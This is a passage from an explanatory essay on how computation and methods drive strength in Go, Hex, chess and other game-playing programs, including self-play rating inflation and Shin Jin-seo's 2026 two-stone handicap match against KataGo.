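The causes of later gains are harder to separate. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero had twice as many blocks as the 3-day version and played six times as many training games, so its self-play took roughly twelve times as much computation. The 40-day version also differed from Master in its training data and inputs, so the 327-point gap between it and Master doesn't measure how much strength computation adds or how much is lost by learning from humans.

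KataGo is the clearest case of better methods replacing computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which had trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo became stronger than ELF after 19 days on at most 28 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years, about one-fiftieth as much computation. By a conservative comparison, KataGo was also at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, a replication that volunteers had trained for several years. Wu gives 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero's Go run, although 5,000 TPUs working for the full 13 days would come to 178 TPU-years.

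One of Wu's main changes resolved a conflict between learning to evaluate positions and learning to choose moves. Each game provides only one result for learning to evaluate positions, so many quick games are better for that than a few slow ones. But to learn better moves, the network needs searches long enough to improve on its first guess. KataGo runs a long search on a random quarter of its turns and a short one on the rest, and trains only on the positions with long searches. The limits are 1,000 and 200 simulations, which average to at most 400 per move, so the same computation produces about two and a half times as many games as it would if every search were long.

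Another change gives the network more detailed feedback. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board it got wrong. KataGo also predicts the final score and who will own each point of the board, so the error shows up in that corner. Wu found that this still helped once the program had reached roughly professional strength. KataGo also learns to predict the opponent's next reply.

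AlphaZero adds random noise to its search so that it sometimes tries unlikely moves. KataGo gives each such move a minimum number of simulations, since a good move can look bad at first. It then removes most of these forced simulations from the training target unless the move turned out well, so that the network does not learn to favour moves that failed. Wu also added layers that summarise the whole board, because ordinary layers cover only a small neighbourhood and a ko fight can depend on stones far away. Some of the gain came from Go-specific inputs. All of these techniques helped in Wu's comparison runs.

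*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts KataGo's gain in efficiency over programs such as ELF at "several orders of magnitude". Wu claimed a factor of 50, which is less than two. The paper also estimates that KataGo's latest networks at the time had used over 15,000 GPU-days of training, compared with 513 for the 2019 run. That is about 29 times as much, but still only 41 GPU-years, a little over half of what ELF used. KataGo's developers kept changing the program during those years, so the improvement since 2019 doesn't isolate the effect of computation either.

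KataGo's strength relative to DeepMind's programs is unknown because DeepMind never released them. Eric Jang told Dwarkesh Patel that he was not certain whether KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero.

### Why self-play ratings overstate progress

A program that trains by self-play faces opponents that play almost the same way it does. Suppose the current version always answers a certain opening with a sequence that loses half a point. The next version learns the refutation, plays that opening whenever it can, and wins most of its games against its predecessor. Its rating rises, but the refutation doesn't help it against a program that never plays the losing sequence.

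In the Life in 19x19 thread, a poster called iopq described this happening with his own program on a 9×9 board. Each generation beat the previous one about 65% of the time and the one before that about 75%, yet every generation scored around 40% against KataGo. A 65% score corresponds to a gain of 108 Elo points, so ten such generations would appear to add more than 1,000 points without any progress against KataGo. The figures are approximate and the post doesn't give the number of games. They are also slightly inconsistent, since two steps of 65% should produce 77.5% rather than 75%. The 9×9 board probably exaggerates the effect too, because a single opening sequence can fill much of it.

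Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias" without some connection to human players, but they don't say by how much. They included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation and kept AlphaGo Fan and three older programs at their earlier ratings. The human matches total ten games, and all of these reference points are much weaker than the 40-day AlphaGo Zero, so the highest ratings depend on games between AlphaGo versions.

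Some of those games are less suspect than others. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and never trained against AlphaGo Lee or Master, so it could not have learned their particular habits. That makes its 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee and its 89–11 win over Master better evidence than its learning curve. Okun reports that the version of Master that played Ke Jie had trained on games by its predecessors, which could have inflated its three-stone advantage over AlphaGo Lee. Even the Zero matches cannot reveal a weakness that all the programs share because of their similar design.

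A chain of self-play comparisons can produce very high ratings. Posters in the thread put Leela Zero's rating at about 16,000, nearly 11,000 points above AlphaGo Zero's. The two scales have different zero points, so the gap doesn't measure inflation, but few people would read it as a difference in strength. One contributor warned that Leela Zero's rating could keep climbing long after the program had stopped improving. KataGo's public training run also rates its networks mainly by games against each other, so its rating curve may also overstate improvement.

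### What a fair 100–0 test would need

None of DeepMind's matches above tests Silver's 2020 prediction that the same algorithm, trained with more computation, would beat its earlier version 100–0. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee used different methods. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero had about twelve times the self-play computation of the 3-day version, but DeepMind published no match between the two, and the 40-day version lost 11 games to Master. Since AlphaZero's networks are not public, only DeepMind can play a successor against the original.

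Others could run a similar test with KataGo, whose code and trained networks are public. They would train it twice with the same method but different amounts of computation, then play the two versions against each other with alternating colours and equal search budgets. The games would need to start from many different openings, because programs that always choose the most-visited move tend to repeat the same games.

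In the forum thread, a poster called hyperpape gave an example of why repetition matters. White has a forced win, and a perfect player faces a copy of itself that is identical except for one losing move as White, in a position that comes up when the perfect player faces itself. In a 100-game match from the empty board, the original wins all 50 games as White because of the forced win, and all 50 as Black because the copy makes the same mistake every time. The score is 100–0, although the two players differ in only one position. Their results would be identical against any opponent who leaves that line of play earlier. A fair test would therefore also play both KataGo networks against unrelated programs.

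## How much strength does each tenfold increase in computation buy?

The cleanest way to measure how computation affects strength is to keep the method fixed and vary only the amount of computation. Doing this in Go takes a great deal of hardware, but Hex can be played on boards of any size, and small boards take little computation to learn. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and measured how far each was from perfect play.

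### Hex from 3×3 to 9×9

Jones varied the computation by changing the number of layers in the network, the number of neurons per layer and the length of the training run. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and each snapshot played 1,024 games against every other one for the same board size, half with each colour. Every player searched 64 positions per move, both in training and in these matches. The training took about 500 GPU-hours in all.

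Each training run's rating followed an S-shaped curve, starting at the level of random play, climbing, and then levelling off. Small networks levelled off early at a low rating, while large ones needed more computation but climbed higher. For each amount of computation, Jones took the best rating that any run had reached with that amount, and he called the resulting line the compute frontier. On every board, the frontier starts flat at the level of random play, rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, and flattens again at zero, the rating of MoHex's perfect play.

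On the rising part, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 500 Elo points. A doubling adds about 150 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 70%. Jones's rule of thumb is that a player with twice its opponent's computation wins two-thirds of the time, slightly less than his slope implies.

His fitted line for this part is

rating = 510 · log₁₀(C) − 430 · s − 4,400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training and s is the length of the board's side. Setting the rating to zero gives the computation needed for perfect play. For a 9×9 board, log₁₀(C) is (4,400 + 3,870)/510, or about 16.2, so training takes roughly 1.6×10^16 operations. Every extra row adds 430/510, or 0.84, to the exponent, and 10^0.84 is about 7. Perfect play therefore takes seven times as much computation each time the side of the board grows by one.

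Jones timed how long networks took to come within 50 Elo points of perfect play on the 9×9 board. The fastest took a little under three hours on one gaming graphics card, an RTX 2080 Ti. A network at that level has an expected score of 43% against MoHex. Only the first player can win against perfect play in Hex, so the network must win about 86% of the games in which it moves first and lose the other one in seven from a winning position. The best networks did better, scoring about even with MoHex over 128 games.

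Jones had wondered whether strength would jump, as it might if a network suddenly discovered a key idea. He found no jumps as computation increased or as boards grew. When he fitted his line to small boards only, it predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as he added board sizes. He warned that this smoothness might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

He also checked whether non-transitivity had distorted the ratings by rating every snapshot from games against a single strong player. The frontier kept its shape, but its slope rose from 510 to 600 points per tenfold increase in computation. These ratings were noisier because very weak players almost never beat a strong one. So the slope depends somewhat on how one measures strength, even in this tightly controlled experiment.

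### The player with the highest number wins

A very simple game produces almost the same pattern. Each player draws as many random numbers as its computation allows, and the player with the highest number wins. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed this model out to Jones.

Suppose one player draws n numbers and the other draws m, all independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, and n of them belong to the first player. The first player's chance of winning is therefore

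P = n / (n + m) = 1 / (1 + m/n)

This matches the Elo formula for a lead of d points when 10^(−d/400) = m/n, so

d = 400 · log₁₀(n/m)

A player with ten times as many draws is exactly 400 points stronger, and a player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. This holds for any continuous distribution of the numbers drawn. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, proved the same result for repeated attempts at a task when only the best attempt counts. They compare language-model agents on programming and research tasks with this rate of 400 points per tenfold increase. The agents tend to gain more than that at small budgets and less at large ones.

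In Hex, Jones's slope is 500 or 600 points, depending on the rating method, so a network gains more from a tenfold increase in computation than it would from ten times as many independent draws. He suggested that playing Hex might amount to picking the best strategy from a pool that grows in proportion to computation, but he would regard the resemblance as a coincidence until someone found it in other games.

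The model has no perfect play, since a higher number is always possible. Adding a ceiling shows how a straight line can end. Suppose each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a perfect strategy, which beats any imperfect one and scores half a point against another perfect one. The gain from each tenfold increase is then as follows.

| Draws before | Draws after | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
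| 10,000 | 100,000 | 400 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 391 |
| 1 million | 10 million | 134 |
| 10 million | 100 million | 0 |

A steady gain from each tenfold increase in computation is poor evidence that the limit is far away. Someone who stopped measuring at a million draws would see an almost straight line, even though only one more tenfold increase would be useful. Jones's frontiers also stay straight until they are close to perfect play.

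Gains can also shrink even when strength has no upper limit. Liu and colleagues analyse a case in which each player picks one general approach at random and then draws variations on it. With enough draws, the result depends almost entirely on which approach each player picked, so a player with ten times as many draws wins barely more than half the time, even though better approaches exist. A program that keeps refining one style of play could stall in the same way, well below perfect play.

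### Two calculations for a 19×19 board

David Silver predicted 100–0 victories. To have an even chance of winning all 100 games, a program needs a lead of about 860 Elo points. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 500 points, gaining that lead takes 10^(860/500), or about 52 times as much compute. If each tenfold increase adds 600 points, it takes 27 times as much.

This calculation assumes that Go has the same slope as Hex and that at least 860 points remain between today's programs and perfect play. In 9×9 Hex, random play and perfect play are about 2,000 points apart, which leaves room for only two successive gains of 860 points. Jones writes that this distance grows by 500 points with each increase in board size, although his fitted parameters imply about 270. Extending these two figures to 19×19 Hex would leave room for roughly five to eight such gains, starting from random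 play. No comparable measurement shows where perfect play falls on Go's rating scale.

The other calculation extends the sevenfold rule. Going from 9×9 to 19×19 means increasing the side of the board by one ten times, and 7^10 is about 2.8×10^8. Multiplying by three GPU-hours gives about 8.5×10^8 GPU-hours, which is nearly 100,000 years on one of Jones's graphics cards or about a year on 100,000 of them. If the rule held, near-perfect play on a 19×19 Hex board would be extremely expensive but possible with enough money. Listing every position would still be impossible, because the board has as many possible arrangements of stones as a Go board.

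There are good reasons to doubt the result even for Hex. The rule comes from seven board sizes, and the calculation extends it by ten more, so any error in the factor compounds ten times. With Jones's alternative ratings, the factor is 9.6 instead of 7, and the total rises to 2×10^10 GPU-hours, 24 times as much. Beyond 9×9, MoHex is no longer a perfect benchmark, so no one could check whether a network had reached perfect play. A search of 64 positions may also not be enough on these larger boards.

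Go is also more complicated than Hex. Hex stones never leave the board, so a 19×19 game lasts at most 361 moves, and a player wins by completing one unbroken chain. Go has captures, ko fights and a score that can turn on half a point. A Go version of the sevenfold rule would need exact results on a range of board sizes, but researchers have proved such results only for boards of up to about 30 intersections. Jones chose Hex partly because rules like ko make other games harder to program.

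Both calculations also treat the method as fixed, but a Go program can gain strength from a more efficient method as well as from more computation. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks without tree search on five games, including 9×9 Go and a larger Hex board. Their method learned up to four times as efficiently as existing ones. At the Hex slope, a fourfold reduction in computation corresponds to about 300 rating points. The 50-fold reduction that David Wu reported for KataGo would correspond to about 850, almost as much as a 100–0 victory requires.

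### Connect Four and Pentago

Other games have different slopes. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-style networks on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which each turn ends with rotating a quarter of the board. They used hidden layers of 4 to 256 neurons and repeated each training run six times from different random starting points. In all, they rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players.

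They describe the results as power laws. Each player i has a strength γᵢ, and its expected score against player j is γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). Its Elo rating is 400 · log₁₀(γᵢ). If strength is proportional to C^α, where C is computation, every tenfold increase in C multiplies strength by 10^α and adds 400α Elo points. In the random-draw model, strength is the number of draws, so α is 1.

| Exponent | Connect Four | Pentago |
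|---|---|---|
| Strength against network size, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Strength against training compute, with the best network size | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Best network size against training compute | 0.62 | 0.63 |

An exponent of 0.55 means that a player gains 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute and scores 59% against an opponent with half as much. Neumann and Gros calculate an exponent of about 1.3 for Jones's Hex data, more than twice as high. They can't explain the difference, which may come from the games or from the networks, since Jones changed both depth and width while they changed only width. They also left most training settings at the software's defaults, and tuning those settings could change the exponents.

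The exponent for the best network size follows from the other two. A network trained until it stops improving has strength proportional to N^0.88, where N is the number of adjustable weights. With the best choice of size, strength is proportional to C^0.55, where C is the amount of computation. Setting these equal gives N proportional to C^(0.55/0.88), or C^0.62. With ten times the computation, the network should therefore be about 4.2 times as large and train on about 2.4 times as many positions. The best use of a fixed amount of computation is to train a large network and stop while it is still improving, because training a small network until it stops improving takes more computation to reach the same strength.

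Connect Four and Pentago have similar compute exponents, but the exponent for Oware, a game in which players move seeds around a row of pits, is only 0.37, or about 150 points per tenfold increase in computation. A single exponent may therefore not fit many games, though the Oware figure is provisional because the training was too short and the largest networks played worse than smaller ones.

The straight lines for Connect Four and Pentago also end near perfect play. The largest Connect Four networks came within ten points of a perfect player. In Pentago, the largest networks approached the strength of a near-perfect opponent that took its early moves from a four-terabyte database of solved positions. Neumann and Gros recalculated the Connect Four ratings using only games against versions of the solver weakened to various degrees. The exponent for network size was almost the same, so it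 did not result from games among similar networks.

If the rule for network size applies to Go, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far too small for the compute used to train them. In that case, DeepMind could have reached a higher rating with the same compute by using networks up to a hundred times as large. Neumann and Gros treat this only as a possibility, because Go is a much larger game and DeepMind used a different type of network. They see a hint of it in DeepMind's training graphs, which rise very slowly towards the end. But the slow rise is weak evidence that AlphaGo Zero's network was too small, because a constant gain per doubling of compute also produces a curve that rises more and more slowly over time, and AlphaGo Zero's gain per doubling had not clearly fallen.

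A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position. Neumann and Gros tested how this affects strength in Connect Four by giving every player the same computation per move, so that larger networks got smaller searches. Strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The best network size for a training budget can therefore be too large for a player with a short time limit.

### How much a larger search adds

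A program can also use more computation to search during play. Search raised the rating of the 40-day AlphaGo Zero about 2,130 points above that of its network alone. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) reports that AlphaZero also gained more from longer thinking time than conventional engines did. That comparison, made with engines from 2017, does not show how far the gains continue as thinking time increases.

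In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured the gains over a much wider range. He trained an AlphaZero-style chess network for two and a half days on eight graphics cards, rented for a total of 43 dollars. He played it against the chess engine Stockfish 13, whose strength he controlled by limiting how many positions it could examine. In each match, the network played both colours from each of 50 openings.

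| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

If choosing a move without search counts as one evaluation, the first two tenfold increases, up to 100 searches, add about 400 points each. The gain per tenfold increase then rises slightly before dropping to 137 points for the last one. Braun also played a match against a second version of Stockfish at each budget. Based on those results, the last two gains are 245 and 179 points, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gains decline in both sets of results.

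The way he ran the searches may explain part of it. At 100 and 1,000 searches, the program finished each walk through the tree before starting the next. At 10,000 it ran four walks at once, and at 100,000 it ran sixteen. Walks that run in parallel can't use one another's results, which makes each one less useful. Draws are also frequent in strong chess, which holds down rating differences.

This flattening reflects a practical limit of the training method, not the limit of chess, since the strongest setting of Stockfish 13 was about 400 points higher in the same rating system. When Braun continued the training, the gains became small with both 64 and 400 searches per move, and he expected more training of the same kind to add at most tens of points. A larger network caught up with the original but had not passed it by the time he stopped. He thought that a substantial improvement would require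 changes such as much larger networks or deeper searches during self-play.

### Trading training for search

Jones measured how far training and search can replace each other in 9×9 Hex. He let his trained networks search between 1 and 512 positions and looked for combinations of training and search that gave the same rating. Ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much search, down to a search of a single position. If ten times the training adds 500 rating points, ten times the search adds about 425 in the part of the curve where both relationships hold.

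He had expected search to need much less computation than training for the same gain in strength. His explanation for the nearly even trade-off between the two is that a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve the network for every position that might arise.

Whether more training or more search is the better use of computation depends on how much the program will play, because a program is trained once but searches on every move. Suppose training takes 100 units of computation and the program will use 2,000 units on search over its lifetime. Ten times the training adds 900 units but cuts search to 133, saving 1,867. If the program would use only 500 units on search, the extra training would save 467, which is less than the 900 it adds.

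The trade-off found in Hex may not hold in larger games. Braun trained a second chess network, 13 times smaller than the first, to imitate it. The small network reached 2,873 points with 100,000 searches per move, while the large one reached 2,925 with 1,000, a difference within the margin of error. So a hundred times as many searches roughly made up for the smaller network. The small network gained 176 points from its last tenfold increase in search. At that rate, it would need more than a hundred times as many searches as it just used to match the large network's 3,251.

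### Faster computers since 1957

The experiments described so far lasted a few days or weeks. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked at decades of chess and Go programs, from Alex Bernstein's 1957 chess program to the strong engines of the late 2010s. They compared each program's Elo rating with the power of the computer that ran it.

In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. This is close to the gain of about 200 points per tenfold increase in speed that the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, expected when planning their machine. In Go, where Thompson and colleagues had usable data only from 1990 onwards, the gain was 246 points.

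The agreement between the two games is less impressive than it looks. Differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in chess ratings but only 49% in Go. A typical Go program's rating is about 400 points above or below the fitted line, which is larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power. The Go ratings are also indirect, because Thompson and colleagues inferred each program's rank from its human opponents and any handicap stones, then converted the rank into Elo. Unlike self-play ratings, these are tied to human players, but converting handicaps into points makes them uncertain.

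The historical slopes also combine the effects of faster computers and better programs. Monte Carlo tree search arrived in Go in 2006 and neural networks followed about a decade later, while hardware kept improving. A comparison across years therefore attributes some of the gains from these inventions to computing power. Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power does cause improvement, since tests in these fields show that the same program plays better with more of it. That supports the direction of the effect but not its size. They also cite an experiment in which a modern chess program reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994, so better software can evidently replace a great deal of hardware.

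The slopes differ enough to change how much computation a 100–0 victory would require. The figures in the last column below are calculated on the assumption that each slope continues for another 860 points.

| Source of the slope | Elo per tenfold | Computation for an 860-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run | about 1,160 | 5.5 times |
| Hex, training compute | 500 | 52 times |
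| Random-draw model | 400 | 140 times |
| Go since 1990, computing power | 246 | 3,100 times |
| Chess since 1957, computing power | 242 | 3,600 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago, training compute | 220 | 8,100 times |

AlphaGo Zero's slope is the outlier. It is based on a gain of 350 points per doubling during part of a single training run, while the Hex, Connect Four and Pentago slopes come from the best of many runs with networks of different sizes. A single run starts below the compute frontier, so it must improve faster than the frontier to reach it, and then falls behind as its network runs out of capacity. The AlphaGo Zero figure may therefore reflect a period of rapid improvement that would not have lasted.

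### Steady progress or diminishing returns?

A constant gain per tenfold increase in computation can be described as either steady progress or diminishing returns. Suppose a program gains 250 Elo points each time its computation grows tenfold, starting from one unit. The first 250 points take 9 additional units, the next 250 take 90, and the 250 after that take 900. Progress is steady on the Elo scale because each new version has the same expected score of 81% against the one before. But the gain per additional unit falls from about 28 points in the first step to 0.28 in the third, so someone paying for the hardware will see steeply diminishing returns.

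Whether returns increase or diminish also depends on the scale. The same Hex results show increasing returns when measured by the strength γ instead of its logarithm. With an exponent of 1.3, doubling the computation multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.5. In Connect Four, with an exponent of 0.55, doubling it multiplies the odds by less than 1.5. In Go, the returns measured in points on the board could be diminishing even where the Elo gains are constant.

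For decades, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear growth in chess programs' ratings. According to Thompson and colleagues, that computing power grew by 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years. At 242 points per tenfold increase, this alone would add about 34 points a year, close to the 38 points a year that the programs actually gained. If hardware prices stop falling, each further tenfold increase will cost ten times as much money, and Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow as buyers lose interest.

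The compute requirement matters most over a long series of improvements, because it multiplies at each step. At the Hex slope, a program that beats its predecessor 100–0 needs about 52 times as much training compute. Three such improvements in a row would need about 140,000 times as much, or about 30 billion times as much at the historical Go slope. Better methods could reduce the compute needed, as KataGo's did, but a 50-fold reduction would offset only about one of the three steps at the Hex slope and less than half of one at the Go slope.

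## How far ahead of the best human players are the programs?

Humans now lose every game they play against the programs without a handicap, so these games can't measure the programs' lead. Ke Jie, for example, lost 0–3 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, and a perfect score gives no finite Elo gap. Handicap games can measure the lead, because a human with a large enough head start wins some of them, and the size of the head start shows how far apart the players are.

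The most serious test of this kind took place in Seoul in July 2026. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took two handicap stones against KataGo in a three-game match and won 2–1.

### The match in Seoul

Shin had five hours per game, after which he would have had to play each move within 30 seconds. KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The Go server Tygem ran the program on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to the Korean newspaper report *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (세계일보). Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo searched 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, comparable to the tens of thousands of simulations AlphaGo probably used against Lee Sedol. Press coverage did not identify which of KataGo's many networks played.

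KataGo also had to stop computing during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese report on the second game. That game lasted 4 hours and 50 minutes, and KataGo's roughly 145 moves could have taken at most 48 minutes of it. If KataGo had also computed during Shin's turns, it would have had about six times as long, but it would have spent part of that time on replies Shin did not choose.

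| Game | Result | Moves | Shin's estimated lead at the start | Shin's lead at the end | Points given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (17 July) | Shin resigned | 245 | 18.5 | −28.8 (estimate) | 47.3 |
| 2 (19 July) | Shin won | 290 | 18.5 | 4.5 | 14 |
| 3 (21 July) | Shin won | 221 | 18.5 | 11.5 | 7 |

Shin had chosen the handicap himself, and he thought three stones would favour him. 류 (2026), in *인공지능 잡으러 신공지능이 간다…신진서 “2승 이상 거두고 싶다*, reports that before the organisers proposed the match, Shin had never won a practice game with two stones against a program of similar strength, and had never lost one with three. He planned to avoid fighting because he put his chances below 10% if a game turned into a fight, and at 60–70% or more if he could reach the late stages with some of his lead intact.

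KataGo upset this plan at the start of the first game with an unusual, distant approach to one of Shin's corner stones. Shin told Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, that the move may have been a mistake of about one point, but that it made a month of preparation useless. A perfect player that minimises its losses would not give up that point, but the move was a good choice for a player that needed its opponent to make mistakes. Later in the game, Shin tried to split White's stones in the centre and lower side, and lost five stones in his own corner.

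In the second game, Shin steered into one of the longest known joseki, which are standard sequences of moves in a corner. The players completed 53 moves in about five minutes and settled almost a quarter of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz in an interview in *go lives* that the sequence is so complicated that a player meeting it for the first time would almost certainly make a mistake. Shin had memorised the correct moves from earlier study with KataGo, whose search does not account for what an opponent has memorised. He then started a fight in the centre and won it.

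The third game was quieter, and Shin was never in serious danger, but he told The Korea Times that he could not confidently say he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones. He also did not think his victory compared with the one even game Lee Sedol won against AlphaGo in 2016. He would like to try again from a less favourable position, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026).

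Shin's caution is justified, because three games are too few to give a precise estimate of his chance of winning each one. If that chance were 20%, he would still win at least two of the three about 10% of the time. If it were 90%, he would lose at least one about 27% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for his chance runs from 9% to 99%. The practice games narrow the estimate somewhat. They suggest that Shin needed a handicap of more than two stones for an even chance of winning before he began preparing for the match, and close to two by the time he played it.

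### What the points show

The value of a two-stone handicap follows roughly from the value of the first move. If a fair komi is about 7 points, the player who moves first on an empty board is 7 points ahead. If that player passes instead, they are 7 points behind, so passing loses about 14 points. A two-stone handicap is equivalent to Black moving first and White then passing, which should put Black 7 + 14 = 21 points ahead, minus the half point of komi that KataGo received. Estimates by Go programs are slightly lower, at about 18.5 points.

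Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so he lost 14 points of his initial lead in the second game and 7 in the third. He lost about one point to KataGo every ten moves in the second game and about one every 16 moves in the third, in which he played about 110 moves.

In an even game with a fair komi, Shin would have started level, so losing 7 points, as he did in his best game, would have meant losing by 7. Morse observed that Black starts about 7 points ahead without komi, so the third game suggests that Shin could have held KataGo to a close game if there were no komi. Morse added that he didn't really believe this.

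One reason for doubt is that neither player was trying to maximise the margin. KataGo mainly maximises its chance of winning, and Shin gave up points to make his victory safer. 세계일보 quotes the commentator Park Jung-sang, a top professional, who was impressed that Shin knowingly accepted a small loss in the upper right in exchange for a simpler position. Some of the 7 points were therefore deliberate concessions, which Shin couldn't have made without a lead to protect. He told 경향신문 (*2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*) that in an even game he would have to fight and create complications, which is where he thinks KataGo is strongest.

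KataGo's play when behind also affects the margin. Its search assumes that the opponent will answer about as well as KataGo itself. When it is 18 points behind, it therefore rates almost every move as losing, and it rates a trap that a human might fall into hardly higher than a quiet move. Shin noticed that KataGo took no desperate risks when it was losing. A human professional in White's position would have gambled, which could have led to a win or a much heavier defeat.

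KataGo has a mode for handicap games. According to Morse, the developers trained KataGo on games in which one side could search many more positions than the other, and the side with the larger search learned to choose aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would struggle to refute. The strange opening in the first game made Morse think that this mode was on, but he believes the organisers had toned down some of the handicap settings for the match. It is therefore unclear how fully the match tested KataGo's ability to give stones.

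The 47-point margin in the first game is an even poorer measure of the gap in strength than the margins of 7 and 14. A player who has fallen behind takes risks to catch up, and these usually make the final deficit larger, as Shin's last attempt, a ko fight, did. Averaging the three games would treat this collapse as a measure of his ordinary play.

Morse attributes the gap to Shin's weaker judgement of positions. In his opinion, Shin read out sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games. But when two lines lead to completely different positions, one leaving Shin ahead by 7 points and the other by 9, he has to judge which is better, and KataGo does this far more accurately. Small errors of this kind, repeated over a hundred moves, would be enough to explain how a player can give back 7 or 14 points without an obvious blunder.

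### Earlier handicap games

In January 2018, Ke Jie, then the best-known player in the world, took a two-stone handicap against Fine Art, a program by the Chinese company Tencent, and resigned after 77 moves. A single game is poor evidence, but Fine Art has since played many professionals online with the same handicap. Morse puts its win rate at about 90%, and slightly lower against the very best players.

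If Shin's chance in each game had been 10%, he would have won at least two of the three less than 3% of the time. So he very probably did better against KataGo than professionals usually do against Fine Art. But Fine Art's opponents had one minute per move in casual games, while Shin had five hours, months of preparation and a large prize. Shin's result is therefore the better guide to the best a human can do with two stones, though the Fine Art games better reflect how a typical professional would do.

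Lee Sedol played his farewell match in December 2019 against HanDol, a program by the Korean company NHN. In the first game he received two stones but gave 7.5 points of komi, which left him a head start of only about 11.5 points on the 2026 estimate. He won after HanDol overlooked a capture. He then lost an even game, and lost the third game on the same terms as the first. Shin was therefore not the first professional to win such a game against a strong program, but HanDol lost because of a single large oversight, while Shin twice defended his lead through a full game.

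Practice games with KataGo suggest a larger gap for most professionals. *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (김, 2026) reports that many could not hold out with three handicap stones, and some lost with four. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on which players count as "the best humans". Morse considers Shin more dominant in Go than Magnus Carlsen is in chess, and Shin may need one fewer stone than many of his colleagues.

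Before the match, many experts would have considered one win for Shin a success, and The Korea Times reports that some analysts thought a six-stone handicap might be necessary. The result is strong evidence that Shin doesn't need six stones, and he had already stopped losing practice games with three. It is weaker evidence about other professionals, but the reported practice games don't suggest that they need six either.

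### Why program ratings do not convert into stones

Adding up the gaps between programs can give an estimated lead of five or six stones over a human of Lee Sedol's strength, but this assumes that programs after AlphaGo Zero kept improving at the same pace. David Silver put AlphaGo Master three stones above AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1. AlphaGo Zero was rated another 327 Elo points higher, which is almost one more stone at the rate of about 370 points per stone implied by the gap between Master and Lee.

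The Elo gap that corresponds to a given head start depends on how consistent the players are. Suppose one player loses 10 fewer points per game than another on average, and the difference varies from game to game along a bell curve. A 10-point head start for the weaker player then makes the game even, however wide the curve is. If the players are inconsistent and the standard deviation is 20 points, the better player wins about 69% of games without a head start, which is a gap of 140 Elo points. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the better player wins about 98% of them, a gap of roughly 650 Elo points.

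David Wu's model supports the same point about players close to perfect play. In a forum discussion with hyperpape, *Human level far below the optimum*, a poster called zermelo concluded that he would call a player close to perfect if a perfect opponent could not beat it after giving it a one-stone handicap, even if the two were more than 1,000 Elo points apart.

Even when testers measure the gap between two programs directly in stones, the result may not apply to humans, because a program may waste its head start on slack moves, as AlphaGo did. Shin, by contrast, built his whole strategy around protecting his lead. He could also study KataGo's habits for months, while the KataGo he faced had learned nothing about him. When a program plays 100 games against an older version, the older version does not prepare in this way.

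Preparation can matter much more than it did in Seoul. Amateurs have beaten KataGo without a handicap by exploiting a blind spot in its play, whereas Shin's wins apparently came from ordinary good Go. The 

program's lead in stones therefore depends on the strategy the human uses.

### Three stones against perfect play

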